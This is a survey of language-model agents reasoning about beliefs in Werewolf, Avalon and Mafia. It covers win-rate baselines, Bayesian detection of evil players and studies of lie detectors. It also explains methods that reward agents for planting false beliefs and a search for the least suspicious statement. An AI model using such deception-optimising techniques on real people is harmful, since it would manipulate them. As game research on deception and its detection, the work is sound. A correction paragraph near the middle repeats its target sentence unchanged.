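# Belief reasoning by language-model agents in Werewolf, Avalon and other hidden-role games

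## Hidden-role games and the beliefs players reason about

In a hidden-role game, or social deduction game, each player secretly belongs to one of two opposing sides. The evil side is a small minority whose members usually know one another and win by staying hidden. The good side is the majority, and most of its members know only their own role. They win by working out who the evil players are. Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff invented in 1986 as a psychology student in Moscow, is the classic example, and Werewolf is the same game with a different story. The board game Avalon and the video game Among Us are later examples.

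Hidden-role games are played mainly by talking. Players accuse each other, make excuses, vouch for each other and vote, and some of them lie. Since 2023, researchers have had language-model agents play these games. Each agent uses a large language model to read the record of the game so far and produce the player's speeches, votes and secret moves. The games are convenient for studying deception because the experimenter knows every role and can check who lied and who was deceived. They also require theory of mind, which means attributing beliefs, goals and intentions to others and using them to predict behavior. Deceivers (players trying to create false beliefs about roles) and detectors (players trying to find out the true roles) both need it.

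### The rules

Mafia alternates between night and day. At night, the Mafia members secretly agree on a player to kill. During the day, the survivors argue about who is responsible and vote to eliminate someone, whose side usually becomes public. The good side wins when the last Mafia member is gone. In most versions, the Mafia wins once it has as many players as the good side, because the good side can no longer outvote it.

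Many groups add good players with special powers. The seer, whom Mafia players call the detective, learns the side of one chosen player each night. A nurse or doctor can shield someone from the night kill. The witch, common in Werewolf, has two single-use potions, one that saves the night's victim and one that kills a player of the witch's choice.

In Among Us, crewmates do tasks around a spaceship while one or more impostors sabotage it and kill them. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the survivors discuss what they saw and may vote a suspect off the ship.

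No one is eliminated in Avalon, so every player keeps talking to the end. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes the five-player version, which has three good players and two evil ones. For each of up to five missions, a leader proposes a team of two or three players, and everyone votes on it publicly. If the team is rejected, the next player proposes one, and the evil side wins after five rejections in a row. If a majority approves the team, each member secretly plays success or failure. Good players must play success, evil players may play either, and a single failure makes the mission fail. The players learn how many failures there were but not who played them.

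In Avalon, the evil side wins if three missions fail. If three succeed, the Assassin, an evil player, gets one guess at which good player is Merlin, who has known the evil players from the start. The good side wins unless that guess is correct.

The six-player version has a few more roles. *Boosting LLM Agents with Recursive Contemplation for Effective Deception Handling* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used it to test language models.

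| Role | Side | Knows at the start | Tries to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin | Good | Who the evil players are | Being Merlin |
| Percival | Good | Which two players are Merlin and Morgana, but not which is which | Any clue to the real Merlin |
| Loyal Servant (two players) | Good | Only their own role | Any clue to the real Merlin |
| Morgana | Evil | Who the Assassin is | Being evil, often by posing as Merlin |
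| Assassin | Evil | Who Morgana is | Being evil, while looking for Merlin |

### Who knows what

The two sides start with very different amounts of information. In the five-player game, there are 60 ways to deal the roles. An ordinary good player knows that two of the other four players are evil but not which two, which leaves six possible pairs. Evil players already know the pair, and the only important fact they lack is which of their three opponents is Merlin.

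A player's belief state is the set of probabilities they currently assign to everyone else's hidden role, and the rules alone do little to narrow it. In a five-player game with two evil players, an ordinary good player starts with six possible evil pairs. If two others go on a mission and it fails, at least one of them is evil, which rules out only the pair made up of the two other players who stayed behind. A good player on the failed team learns much more, since their one teammate must be evil. Players have to infer the rest from how people propose, vote and talk. Good players get even less information in Mafia, which has no missions. They learn only who has died, how people voted and what people say.

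Players with secret knowledge put themselves at risk by sharing it openly. If Merlin simply names the evil players, the good side may well win its three missions, but the Assassin will then know exactly whom to pick. In the University of Idaho Library's catalogue entry for the game, *The Resistance. Avalon*, Merlin may speak of the evil players "only in riddles". According to the role descriptions in *InMind* (2025), which studies whether language models can pick up an individual human's style of reasoning, even a Loyal Servant with no secret knowledge should avoid voicing suspicions too openly, to protect Merlin's cover. Merlin is harder to identify if every good player sounds a little unsure. The seer in Werewolf has a similar problem, because a seer who announces a discovery on the first day is the obvious victim on the second night.

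Good players can deceive too. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of annotated Avalon games for training lie detectors, defines deception as intentionally leading a target to form or keep a belief that the deceiver thinks is false, in order to advance the deceiver's own goal. By that definition, a Merlin who passes for an ordinary servant is deceiving the Assassin, and often the rest of the good side as well.

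### Beliefs about other players, and about what they believe

Researchers classify reasoning about beliefs by order. A first-order belief is what a player thinks about another player's role, beliefs or intentions. A second-order belief is what a player thinks others believe about that player.

An example from Wang and colleagues shows both first-order and second-order beliefs. Player 1 is Morgana, who claims to be on the good side and asks for a place on the next team. Player 5, a Loyal Servant, believes the claim. Player 6 is Merlin, whose first-order beliefs are that Player 1 wants to sabotage the mission and that Player 5 has been deceived. These beliefs are enough for Merlin to want Player 1 kept off the team. To decide what to say, Merlin also needs the second-order belief that hinting at Player 1's role would lead the others to conclude that Player 6 is Merlin. It is safer to say that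 Player 1 seems a bit suspicious after the last failed mission, because any servant could have said that.

Wang and colleagues' prompting method, recursive contemplation (ReCon), has an agent go through both of these steps before it speaks. In the first-order step, the agent mostly has to guess the other players' roles, so "first-order" here covers guesses about hidden facts as well as about minds.

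Studies also define first- and second-order reasoning differently. Saad and colleagues take the perspective of a player trying to detect deception. Their first-order question is what player X believes, and their second-order question is what player X wants me to believe, and why. The second question concerns X's intentions, so it would still count as first-order under the definitions above. When two papers both report that "second-order reasoning" helped, one may therefore mean that it helped an agent refine its own speech, and the other that it helped an agent detect deception in another player's speech.

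### Why a win rate is not a measure of skill

Most studies of these games count wins, which are the easiest result to measure, but the rules seldom give the two sides equal chances. In the all-human games of five-player Avalon that Serrino and colleagues collected from a popular website, the good side won 40.3% and the evil side 59.7%. An evil team of language models that wins 60% of its games against equally able opponents is therefore winning about as often as its role alone would lead us to expect.

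The evil side can also win without telling a convincing lie. The same study introduced DeepRole, a program that plays Avalon by calculation and without talking. When copies of DeepRole filled all five seats, the evil side won 65.6% of the games, hiding through its votes, its proposals and its choice of when to sabotage.

Avalon's last step makes wins and losses even harder to interpret. With three good players, an Assassin who guesses at random finds Merlin one time in three. A good side that identified both evil players perfectly and never lost a mission would still lose a third of its games to luck. If the Assassin does better than chance, the good side has failed to hide Merlin, which is a different skill from detecting evil players.

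In a simple game of Mafia, one can calculate the results expected from chance alone by assuming that the group always votes at random. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used a version with six players, one of them Mafia, and a night kill before anyone speaks, to study how well weaker AI models can oversee stronger ones.

The first night leaves five players, so the first vote hits the Mafia member with probability 1/5 and the good side wins at once. With probability 4/5 a villager goes instead. Another villager dies that night, three players remain, and the second vote hits the Mafia member with probability 1/3. If that vote misses too, one villager faces one Mafia member and the Mafia wins. The good side's total chance is

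1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15, or about 47%.

Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, gives the general rule. Write w(n, m) for the Mafia's chance of winning when n players, m of them Mafia, are about to vote at random. The vote removes a citizen with probability (n − m)/n and a Mafia member with probability m/n, and the following night removes one more citizen, so

w(n, m) = (n − m)/n × w(n − 2, m) + m/n × w(n − 2, m − 1).

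For a single Mafia member facing a first vote among five players, this is 4/5 × 2/3 = 8/15, which is 1 minus the 7/15 above.

The baseline is sensitive to details that a paper may mention only in passing. Adding a seventh player, one more villager, lowers the good side's chance of winning from 47% to 37.5%, because it still gets only two votes before the Mafia draws level and each vote must find the Mafia member among more players. Migdał found the same odd-even effect in general, with one extra citizen sometimes helping the Mafia. The ending rule matters even more. If the seven-player game continues when one villager faces one Mafia member, and a coin toss decides the last vote, the good side's chance rises from 37.5% to almost 69%. Two studies of "Mafia with one Mafia member" can therefore report very different win rates for players of identical ability.

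### What numbers and detectives do to the balance

Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) proved in *Mafia* that, in a game without detectives, voting at random is the best the citizens can do against a Mafia that plays perfectly. The 47% therefore need not mean that the good side is not trying.

Their argument is that whatever procedure the citizens adopt for choosing a suspect, each Mafia member can follow it too. Nothing then distinguishes the two groups, and the vote falls on a random person. The citizens can also guarantee a random choice. Everyone announces a number at the same moment, the group adds the numbers up, and the remainder after dividing by the number of players determines the victim. If even one player picks their number at random, the result is random, and the citizens can enforce it as long as they are the majority.

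If the good side wins more than the baseline 47% of six-player games, it has found something in its opponents' words or votes that gave them away. If it wins less, it would have done better to draw lots, and the discussion has probably misled it. The proof assumes that players can announce their numbers simultaneously, which the usual speaking order in a language-model game does not allow. It also assumes that the Mafia never makes a revealing mistake. Real players do, so lying and detecting lies can move results away from the theorem's prediction.

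The same paper gives the Mafia size at which the two sides have comparable chances. With R players in total and no detectives, it is of the order of √R. In the simulations, even odds came at about 0.643√R, or some 6 Mafia members among 100 players and 64 among 10,000. Such a small informed minority can compete because it kills a citizen every night, while the citizens' random votes only occasionally find a Mafia member. Yao (2008), in *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games*, objected that the theorem as stated does not establish the square-root rule, and then derived the rule another way. The objection looks weak, because Yao's counterexample lets the bounds change with the number of players and the theorem does not.

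With a single detective, the sides are evenly matched only when the Mafia makes up a fixed fraction of all the players, however many there are. One detective lives long enough to check perhaps half the Mafia, and in a large game the other half would still be far more than √R. Braverman and colleagues therefore construct a strategy that relies on finding innocent players. The detective checks players at random for a set number of rounds, then sends every cleared citizen an encrypted list of all the cleared citizens and asks the group to vote the detective out. The elimination reveals the detective's role, which proves the list is genuine. The citizens on the list can then trust one another and steer the daily vote in secret, much as the Mafia coordinates its kills.

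This plan needs private messages and anonymous ballots. Without them, the detective can wait until more than half the survivors are cleared and then publish the list, which gives the citizens a real but less secure chance of winning. Either way, the detective does well to pose as an ordinary citizen for most of the game, even in a model that leaves out psychology.

### Separating the liar's skill from the detector's

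Even with a known baseline, win rates are hard to interpret because they depend on how both sides play. If the evil side starts winning more, it may have become better at lying, or its opponents may have become more gullible.

One remedy is to rate each model twice. Engels and colleagues played many models against one another and gave each of them one Elo rating for its games as the Mafia and another for its games as the villagers. An Elo rating is a score computed from wins and losses, in which the gap between two ratings predicts the chance of winning:

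P(villagers win) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_Mafia − E_villagers)/400)).

Players with equal ratings have even odds, a player with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead wins about 91%. Because the ratings account for opponents' strength, they distinguish a strong liar from a model that only faced weak detectors. But they also reflect any advantage the rules give a role, so a model with a higher Mafia rating than villager rating is not necessarily better at lying than at detecting lies. Comparing models within the same role is safer.

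Another remedy is to ignore who wins. Saad and colleagues removed Merlin and the Assassin from Avalon and fixed the mission results in advance, so that good won 115 games and evil won 135 regardless of the players' ability. After each round, one good player, the Investigator, names the players it suspects, and the score depends on whether those suspicions are correct. This measures detection cleanly, but a correct suspicion no longer affects the outcome of the game.

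Players on both sides use the same kind of reasoning about beliefs. In Avalon, Merlin considers how a remark will sound to the Assassin, and Morgana considers how one will sound to Percival. A prompt that makes a model better at one of these tasks should make it better at the other, and a model that is good at guessing what others believe can use that skill to expose a lie or to tell one. Researchers can test whether the added reasoning helps liars or lie detectors more by running the same game with it on neither side, on one side only, and on both.

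*Correction to the sentence on Yao's objection above, which came out garbled: it should read "The objection looks weak, because Yao's counterexample lets the bounds change with the number of players and the theorem does not."*

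## Inferring who is on the evil side

A detector in a hidden-role game starts with a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible arrangement of roles. Each time it sees evidence, such as a mission result, a vote or a claim, it updates these probabilities and then votes against the player who looks most suspicious. Bayes' rule gives the correct update. The new probability of an arrangement is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the likelihood of the evidence, which is how probable that evidence would be if the arrangement were the true one.

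The likelihood is the hard part. It depends on how evil players behave, and they choose their behavior in order to mislead the detector.

### One mission, worked through

Suppose two of five players, A to E, are evil, and an onlooker who knows nobody's role wants to identify them. The ten possible evil pairs are equally likely at first. Each player appears in four of them, so everyone starts with a 40% chance of being evil. A and B then go on a two-person mission (many papers call it a quest), and the onlooker learns only whether it succeeded.

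If evil players always sabotage, a failure rules out CD, CE and DE, the three pairs in which both players stayed behind. A and B each appear in four of the seven remaining pairs, so each is evil with probability 4/7, or 57%. C, D and E each appear in two, which gives them a probability of 2/7, or 29%. A success would have cleared A and B and raised the probability for each of the others to 2/3.

Now let each evil player on a mission sabotage it only half the time. The mission succeeds with probability 1/4 if A and B are both evil (one pair), 1/2 if exactly one of them is (six pairs), and 1 if neither is (three pairs). A belongs to the first pair and to three of the six, so

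P(A evil | success) = (1/4 + 3 × 1/2) / (1/4 + 6 × 1/2 + 3 × 1) = 1.75 / 6.25 = 0.28.

The success that used to prove A innocent now only lowers suspicion of A from 40% to 28%. The detector therefore needs a model of the deceiver's policy, meaning how likely an evil player is to take each action in each situation.

Failures are much less sensitive to that policy than successes. Write q for the probability that an evil player on a mission lets it succeed. Then

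P(A evil | success) = (q² + 3q) / (q² + 6q + 3)

P(A evil | failure) = (4 + q) / (7 + q).

As q increases from 0 towards 1, the first probability rises from 0 to 40%, while the second rises only from 57% to 62.5%. A detector that assumes constant sabotage can therefore greatly overrate the trustworthiness of an evil player who holds back on an early mission. However, holding back gives the good side one of the three successes it needs.

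Small changes in what the detector knows also change the probabilities. If players see the number of failures and evil players always sabotage, a single failure rules out the pair AB, so A and B each have a 1/2 probability of being evil and the others 1/3. A good player has fewer pairs to consider than the onlooker because they know their own side. If E is good, stayed behind, and sees that there was a failure but not how many, the probabilities for E are 3/5 each for A and B and 2/5 each for C and D.

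To choose the next team, a detector has to consider players together. After the failure in the always-sabotage case, C and D are each innocent with probability 5/7. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 51% chance that both are innocent, but the true chance is 3/7, or 43%, because exactly two players are evil, so if one player is innocent, the others are more likely to be evil. C and D are still a better team than A and C, who are both innocent with probability 2/7.

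### Learning the deceiver's policy from play

DeepRole, which Serrino and colleagues built to play without dialogue, is an ancestor of the language-model detectors. It gets its model of the deceiver by playing against itself. Its planning procedure, counterfactual regret minimization, plays a situation out many times and makes an action more likely whenever it would have paid off better than the alternatives. This produces a strategy for every role, which the program then uses as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. For each of the 60 ways to deal the roles,

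new probability ∝ 1/60 × (1 if the deal fits the public record, otherwise 0) × the probability that each player would have acted as they did.

The middle term, the deduction step, is necessary because the program calculates each player's likelihood separately. If A and B are both good, each was certain to play success, so neither one's behavior looks unlikely on its own. Without the deduction step, the program would still give some probability to both being good even after their mission failed. The version without it was the weakest of those Serrino and colleagues compared.

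DeepRole's strategy, learned from self-play, transferred fairly well to games with people, who may hide in ways the program never tries. When DeepRole joined four humans, its side won 60.0% of 80 games, compared with 48.1% for a fifth human in the same seat. On the good side, where detection matters most, DeepRole won 51.4% of its games, compared with 40.3% for the human. The 51.4% comes from only 37 games and has a standard error of about 8 points, so the advantage in detection is uncertain. The humans could chat freely, and DeepRole ignored everything they wrote.

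### Leaving the probabilities to a graph

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a puzzle with five players, A to E, two of whom are evil. A and B's mission fails, and then C and D's mission fails too. Each team must contain one evil player, so E is certainly innocent. The puzzle also says that each evil player sabotages 70% of the time, but this doesn't affect the answer, because the four remaining pairs make the two failures equally likely. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got it wrong. The incorrect answer shown in the paper gives every player a 50% chance of being evil, which is right for A, B, C and D but wrong for E.

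Rahimirad and colleagues therefore built GRAIL, an Avalon agent in which a separate program does the probabilistic inference and the language model handles the conversation. GRAIL plays only on the good side, in a six-player game with two evil players and no special roles. Each round has four steps.

1. A small neural network estimates how likely each player is to be evil, given the teams, votes and mission results so far. It learned this from more than 100,000 games that people played online, without their chat.
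2. The language model reads the new messages and answers, for each player, whether suspicion should go up, go down or stay the same. The program turns the answer into a starting probability slightly above 0.5, slightly below it, or exactly 0.5.
3. A factor graph combines these estimates with the rule that exactly two players are evil. A factor graph is a network that links uncertain quantities to the constraints and probabilities connecting them.
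4. The agent approves a team only if every member is more likely good than evil, with an exception for the first proposal, which it always approves. The language model receives the probabilities and writes a message that fits them.

GRAIL's model of the deceiver comes from human records, while DeepRole's comes from self-play. The language model never has to produce a number, because language models often handle numbers badly.

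GRAIL's graph compares the single most likely arrangement in which a player is evil with the most likely one in which that player is good, rather than adding up all the arrangements on each side. Its output is therefore not quite a probability in the sense of the worked example. Applied to the seven equally likely pairs above, this method would put every player at 1/2 and lose the difference between 4/7 and 2/7. GRAIL relies on the neural network's separate estimates to tell such players apart.

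In tests between agents, teams of four good players played against teams of two evil players, with 20 games per pairing. GRAIL and ReCon both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The table shows the share of games that the good side won.

| Good side | Against ReCon | Against DeepSeek-R1 | Against o4-mini | Against random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 45% | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
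| ReCon | 15% | 50% | 25% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 5% | 25% | 50% | 70% |

GRAIL's lead over the full DeepSeek-R1 was three games in 80, so the two were about equally good. But GRAIL used far fewer output tokens, about 4,000 per game compared with about 45,000 for the reasoning agents. It still won 75% of its games with the language model's judgments switched off and an 8-billion-parameter model writing the messages. When Rahimirad and colleagues switched off the graph instead, the win rate dropped sharply with smaller models.

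Larger models were not always better at detecting evil players. Without a graph, an agent running on Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did worse than the same agent with 70 billion. From the chat logs, Rahimirad and colleagues concluded that the larger model was too compliant, letting evil players join the team when they asked.

These opponents were probably easier to detect than a careful deceiver would be. The instructions for the evil reasoning agents made sabotage the default, and in the worked example, mission results are most informative when evil players always sabotage. Against human evil players, GRAIL still separated the two sides but was much less certain, and the chat changed its estimates more. Rahimirad and colleagues attribute this to people deceiving better than the language models.

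In the trial with people, two humans played the evil side against three agents and one human, and none of the humans knew that agents were taking part. The good side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL (67%) and 4 of 15 with o4-mini (27%), a difference that just misses conventional statistical significance (p = 0.054). The comparison also favors GRAIL somewhat, because o4-mini had played the good side much worse than DeepSeek-R1, which was too slow and unreliable to use in live games. GRAIL's votes on proposed teams are better evidence of its detection skill, because they distinguished all-good teams from the rest significantly better than the human players' votes did.

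One agent that was good at detecting evil players could do little alone. Against o4-mini, the good side won 25% of games with one GRAIL agent and three ReCon teammates, 65% with two GRAIL agents and 90% with three. The voting rule probably explains much of this, because a team that both evil players support needs only two more votes to pass. A lone detector has to persuade its teammates, and Rahimirad and colleagues admit that GRAIL often failed to explain its reasoning persuasively.

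### Claims and accusations as evidence

In Mafia and Werewolf, most of the evidence is talk and votes. *Revac* (Arya, Anish and Ranjan, 2026) describes a Mafia agent that turns the conversation into a graph. An accusation or a vote becomes a negative link from one player to another, and a defense becomes a positive link. Two players who keep defending each other, especially while one is under suspicion, may be Mafia partners. The agent also keeps a written profile of each player's claims and past votes, so it can notice contradictions several rounds later.

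In one game, Revac inferred who was Mafia by considering how the players' claims supported or undermined each other. Players 0 and 3 each claimed to be the detective and named the other as Mafia. Nobody had died that night, and Players 4 and 5 each claimed to be the doctor. Player 4 claimed to have protected Player 3, and Player 5 claimed to have protected themselves. Revac judged Player 4's story suspiciously convenient for Player 3 and noted that Player 5's story explained why nobody had died. It correctly concluded that Players 3 and 4 were the Mafia.

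Revac won the open division of the social deduction track in MindGames Arena, a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Its rating was 13.9, against 7.8 for the runner-up. The rating covers the whole agent, including a component that chooses its tone, so it does not measure how much the graph contributed. A separate test of role identification had only 13 cases. With GPT-5-mini as the underlying model, accuracy rose from 62% in the first version to 74% with the graph and profiles and 89% in the final version, but other models gained much less.

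The weight of a claim should depend on who makes it. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a Werewolf agent that multiplies the strength of each piece of evidence by the observer's trust in its source. Trust can even reverse the conclusion drawn from an accusation. A villager's accusation reflects honest suspicion, so it is some evidence against the target. A werewolf knows who the other werewolves are and will usually accuse a villager, so an accusation from a known werewolf is evidence that the target is innocent.

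Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, tested whether language models make this adjustment without a formula. They used 1,224 messages from 200 seven-player Werewolf games between language models. In each message, one player accused another or voiced a suspicion. The tested model took the position of a surviving good player and rated both the accuser and the target from −3 (surely good) to +3 (surely a werewolf). It then read the message and reported how far each rating should move, again from −3 to +3.

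The main test covered 40 configurations of open-weight models with 1 to 120 billion parameters. Before reading the message, the models already rated true werewolves as more suspicious than true villagers, by 0.80 points for the smallest models and about 1.3 for those above 10 billion parameters. But a direct accusation raised suspicion of its target whichever side it came from, by 0.98 points on average when the accuser was a villager and 0.74 when the accuser was a werewolf. Accusing someone also usually lowered suspicion of the accuser. For werewolves, the average drop was 0.34 points, although the effect almost disappeared in models with 30 billion parameters or more.

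Trust explains much of the difference between models. The table shows the average change in suspicion of the target when the accuser was a werewolf.

| Models | Accuser trusted | Neutral | Accuser distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion parameters | +0.72 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| 30 billion or more | +1.00 | +0.60 | −0.12 |
| Six frontier models | +0.81 | +0.05 | −0.62 |

In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues tested six frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When these models distrusted the accuser, they became less suspicious of the target, in line with Bayes' rule. Across all direct accusations by werewolves, they lowered their suspicion of the target by 0.13 and raised their suspicion of the accuser by 0.50. The claim that models are swayed by accusations from either side therefore applies to the open-weight models but not to the frontier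 models overall.

A werewolf who has earned trust can still mislead a frontier model. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model's failure to consider that a trusted speaker may be lying. That criticism seems only partly fair, because much of the damage happened earlier, when the model came to trust the werewolf. An observer who believes a player is good should take that player's accusations seriously, and can tell a trusted werewolf from a trusted villager only if something in the message gives the werewolf away.

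The fall in suspicion of the accuser is harder to defend. Accusing someone is a sign of innocence only if good players do it more often than evil ones, and werewolves have strong reasons to accuse others. Each model also saw its earlier rating before giving the new one, which may have affected the size of the shifts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this could have anchored the answers.

### Training a detector on scripted deception

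A detector can also learn from annotated examples of lying. AVCORP, published by Saad and colleagues in November 2026, provides 250 synthetic Avalon games with 5,000 utterances, 4,000 of them labelled with the speaker's tactic. The 37 tactics are arranged by how the utterance relates to the truth and what social aim it serves. Some are outright lies, but others, such as "truthful misdirection" (giving accurate details that distract from what matters), contain nothing false, so a detector that only checks facts would miss them. The tactics also include those of players on the good side, such as honest mistakes and over-explaining.

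The remaining 1,000 utterances come from the Investigator, the good player who names suspects. Each has a reasoning trace, a structured record of how the Investigator reached its conclusion. For every other player, the trace lists the best explanation of their behavior if they are good, the best explanation if they are evil, one of five levels of suspicion, and what that player believes. For strong suspects, it also lists what the player wants others to believe. In one example, a player whose mission has just failed deflects an accusation, and the Investigator infers that the player hopes ambiguity will delay the group's verdict.

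GPT-5.4 wrote two candidate traces for each round, one with an adapted version of ReCon and one with ReAct, a prompting method that alternates between reasoning and checking specific evidence. A Claude model then chose between them. ReCon supplied 65.5% of the chosen traces, although ReAct averaged slightly higher on the four quality criteria (3.9 against 3.8). In 79% of the pairs, both traces had a perfect score, and the Claude model, which had access to the true roles, picked the one it considered stronger.

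Knowing the roles could have biased the judge towards traces that happened to guess correctly. Two people who did not know the roles each agreed with the judge on at least 96 of 100 pairs, which suggests that the bias was small. The preference for ReCon concerns the quality of the written reasoning. It is not evidence that ReCon catches more liars, because Saad and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the two methods separately.

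The chosen traces were correct about both evil players at the end of 93.2% of the 250 games. The pair could be deduced from mission results alone in only 12 games. In the other 238, a random choice among the pairs that fit the results would be right 28.9% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the traces. Saad and colleagues credit the dialogue for the difference. Some of it may have come from proposals and votes, which the game generator produced with rules that depend on the players' roles.

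A program or another model assigned a tactic to every speaker in these games. Tactics change from round to round as a player comes under more suspicion, but all the other players' lines were written before the Investigator's reasoning, so no deceiver can try a different lie in response to the Investigator's suspicions. AVCORP therefore tests whether a detector can recognize known forms of deception, which is easier than catching an opponent who is adapting to evade that particular detector.

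Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 225 of the games. They first trained it to imitate the chosen traces and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. A model could score well on several of the first rewards without identifying the evil players, and the version that learned only the traces named about three suspects per round when there were two evil players. With revised rewards for judging each player's side correctly and ranking evil players as more suspicious than good ones, that version's rate of exact verdicts rose from 33% to 64%. The best detector also learned to label tactics.

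On the 25 games held out from training, a verdict counted as exact only if it named both evil players and no one else.

| Detector | Exact verdicts out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Best trained Qwen3-8B | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B before training, same prompt | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |

A small model can evidently match much larger ones on the kind of game it trained on. The ranking at the top is uncertain, because only two games separate first place from third and the best detector comes from a single training run. The frontier models also had no training on these games.

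For a harder test, Saad and colleagues had the detectors judge 20 six-player Avalon games between people from a Loyal Servant's position. The games included the usual special roles. Every trained version was better than the untrained model at naming suspects from round to round, mainly because it missed fewer evil players. The final verdicts did not improve reliably. The best detector from the synthetic games named the exact pair of evil players in 7 of the 20 games. The untrained model did so in 4 games with the same prompt and in 8 with the prompt that asked only for a trace.

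The wording of the instructions affected the results more than the training did. The untrained model got 8 games right, but only 1 with a minimal prompt that did not say how many players to name.

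## Predicting how one's own words will be received

A player who understands how detectors update their beliefs can draft a statement, estimate how it will change each listener's suspicion of the speaker, and then keep the draft, revise it or choose another. ReCon prompts an agent to make this estimate, which is a second-order belief, while other systems calculate it or train an agent on it.

Measurements by Yang and colleagues show why a speaker has to consider each listener separately. Among models with at least 30 billion parameters, a werewolf's accusation lowered an observer's suspicion of the werewolf by 0.43 points if the observer had trusted the werewolf, and raised it by 0.47 points if the observer had distrusted the werewolf. If four of five such listeners trust the werewolf and the fifth distrusts it, an accusation should change their total suspicion of the werewolf by 4 × (−0.43)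 + 0.47 = −1.25 points. If two trust it and three distrust it, the same accusation should add 0.55 points.

Across all 40 open-weight configurations, a werewolf that only hinted that someone was suspicious reduced suspicion of itself by 0.40 points, slightly more than with a direct accusation. The hint raised suspicion of the target by only 0.30 points, less than half as much as a direct accusation did. A hint is enough for a werewolf that mainly wants to look innocent, but one that needs a villager voted out that day should probably accuse directly.

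### Rewarding an agent for misleading others

Before language-model agents played these games, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, made other players' false beliefs part of an agent's reward. Their game, Rescue the General, takes place on a grid. Four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, one red soldier tries to find and kill the general, and one green soldier only collects wood. Red can see which team nearby soldiers belong to, but blue and green cannot. The soldiers cannot talk, so they can reveal their team only by how they move and shoot.

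How much an action reveals depends on what the observer knows. If a blue soldier knows that red can see the general, a shot by red toward the general looks like an attempt to kill him, but the same shot may reveal little to a soldier who doesn't know where the general is. Red therefore has to estimate how the situation looks to the blue soldier, including what the soldier thinks red has seen.

The method, which Aitchison and colleagues call Bayesian belief manipulation, makes three assumptions:

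- Observers update their beliefs about roles by Bayes' rule. The actual observers were neural networks that did no explicit Bayesian calculation, so this is an approximation.
- Everyone knows how each role tends to play, but not which role a particular soldier has.
- Reasoning stops at second order, because earlier simulations had found little benefit in deeper recursion.

For an action a, the deceiver estimates

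ρ = π_true(a) / Σ_z π_z(a) P(z).

π_z(a) is the probability that a soldier with role z would take action a in the situation as the observer understands it, and P(z) is the observer's current probability that the deceiver has role z. The numerator uses the deceiver's true role. By Bayes' rule, seeing the action will multiply the observer's belief in that role by ρ. The deceiver receives a bonus of −log ρ, which is positive when the belief falls and negative when it rises.

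This example uses invented numbers to show how the bonus works. A blue soldier knows that the other five are three blue, one green and one red, so it first gives each of them a 20% probability of being red. Suppose a red soldier would search an empty part of the map with probability 0.6, and a green or blue soldier would do so with probability 0.1. Then ρ = 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 3. If red searches there, the blue soldier's belief that it is red rises from 20% to 60%, and red loses 1.10 points. If red instead lingers among the trees, which green does with probability 0.6 and red and blue with probability 0.1, ρ is 0.5. The belief falls to 10% and red gains 0.69 points.

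The bonus discourages pointless deception. Red gains almost nothing by misleading a soldier who is already certain of red's role, and it is generally not penalized for acting like red when nobody can see it.

Aitchison and colleagues trained each agent to predict what the others believed about it, using the others' actual predictions as the correct answers. They removed this prediction module after training, so the finished agent makes no such predictions during play. It follows the habits it learned when its reward depended on those predictions.

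Four sets of agents trained with the bonus for red, and four trained without it. Blue soldiers who trained against the deceptive red gave players' true roles an average probability of 0.617, compared with 0.707 for those who trained against the ordinary red. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Aitchison and colleagues also say that the deceived soldiers did worse than if they had seen nothing and guessed from the team sizes, and they calculate that such guessing would score 0.659. That baseline looks too high. The averages are geometric, so a blue soldier that gives its own role a probability of 1, each blue teammate's 3/5 and each of the other two soldiers' 1/5 would score about 0.45. The deceived soldiers had therefore probably still learned something from what they saw.

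False beliefs gave red only a small advantage. Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, where a loss is −10 and a win is +10, and the difference appeared only at the end of training. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against the deceptive red but eventually did as well as before. Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive, either because deception helped little in this game or because it was hard to discover.

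### Searching for the least suspicious statement

MultiMind, a Werewolf agent from 2025, makes its forecast during the game. It takes in facial expressions and tone of voice as well as words, and a separate model predicts how suspicious each player is of every other player. Write s_j(u) for the suspicion that listener j is likely to have of the speaker after statement u. The agent looks for the statement that makes the total as small as possible:

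u* = argmin_u Σ_j s_j(u), summed over all the other players.

Comparing every possible conversation would take far too long, so MultiMind uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that samples possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones.

1. Starting from the current conversation, it follows statements that have scored well so far, while still giving some attention to those it has rarely tried.
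2. It adds a new candidate statement.
3. It simulates how the conversation might continue and predicts how much suspicion the speaker would then face.
4. It passes this score back to the statements that led there, which makes the search more or less likely to return to them.

When the search ends, the agent makes the statement that performed best in it. Looking ahead helps because a denial may calm the next speaker but lead to a damaging question two turns later.

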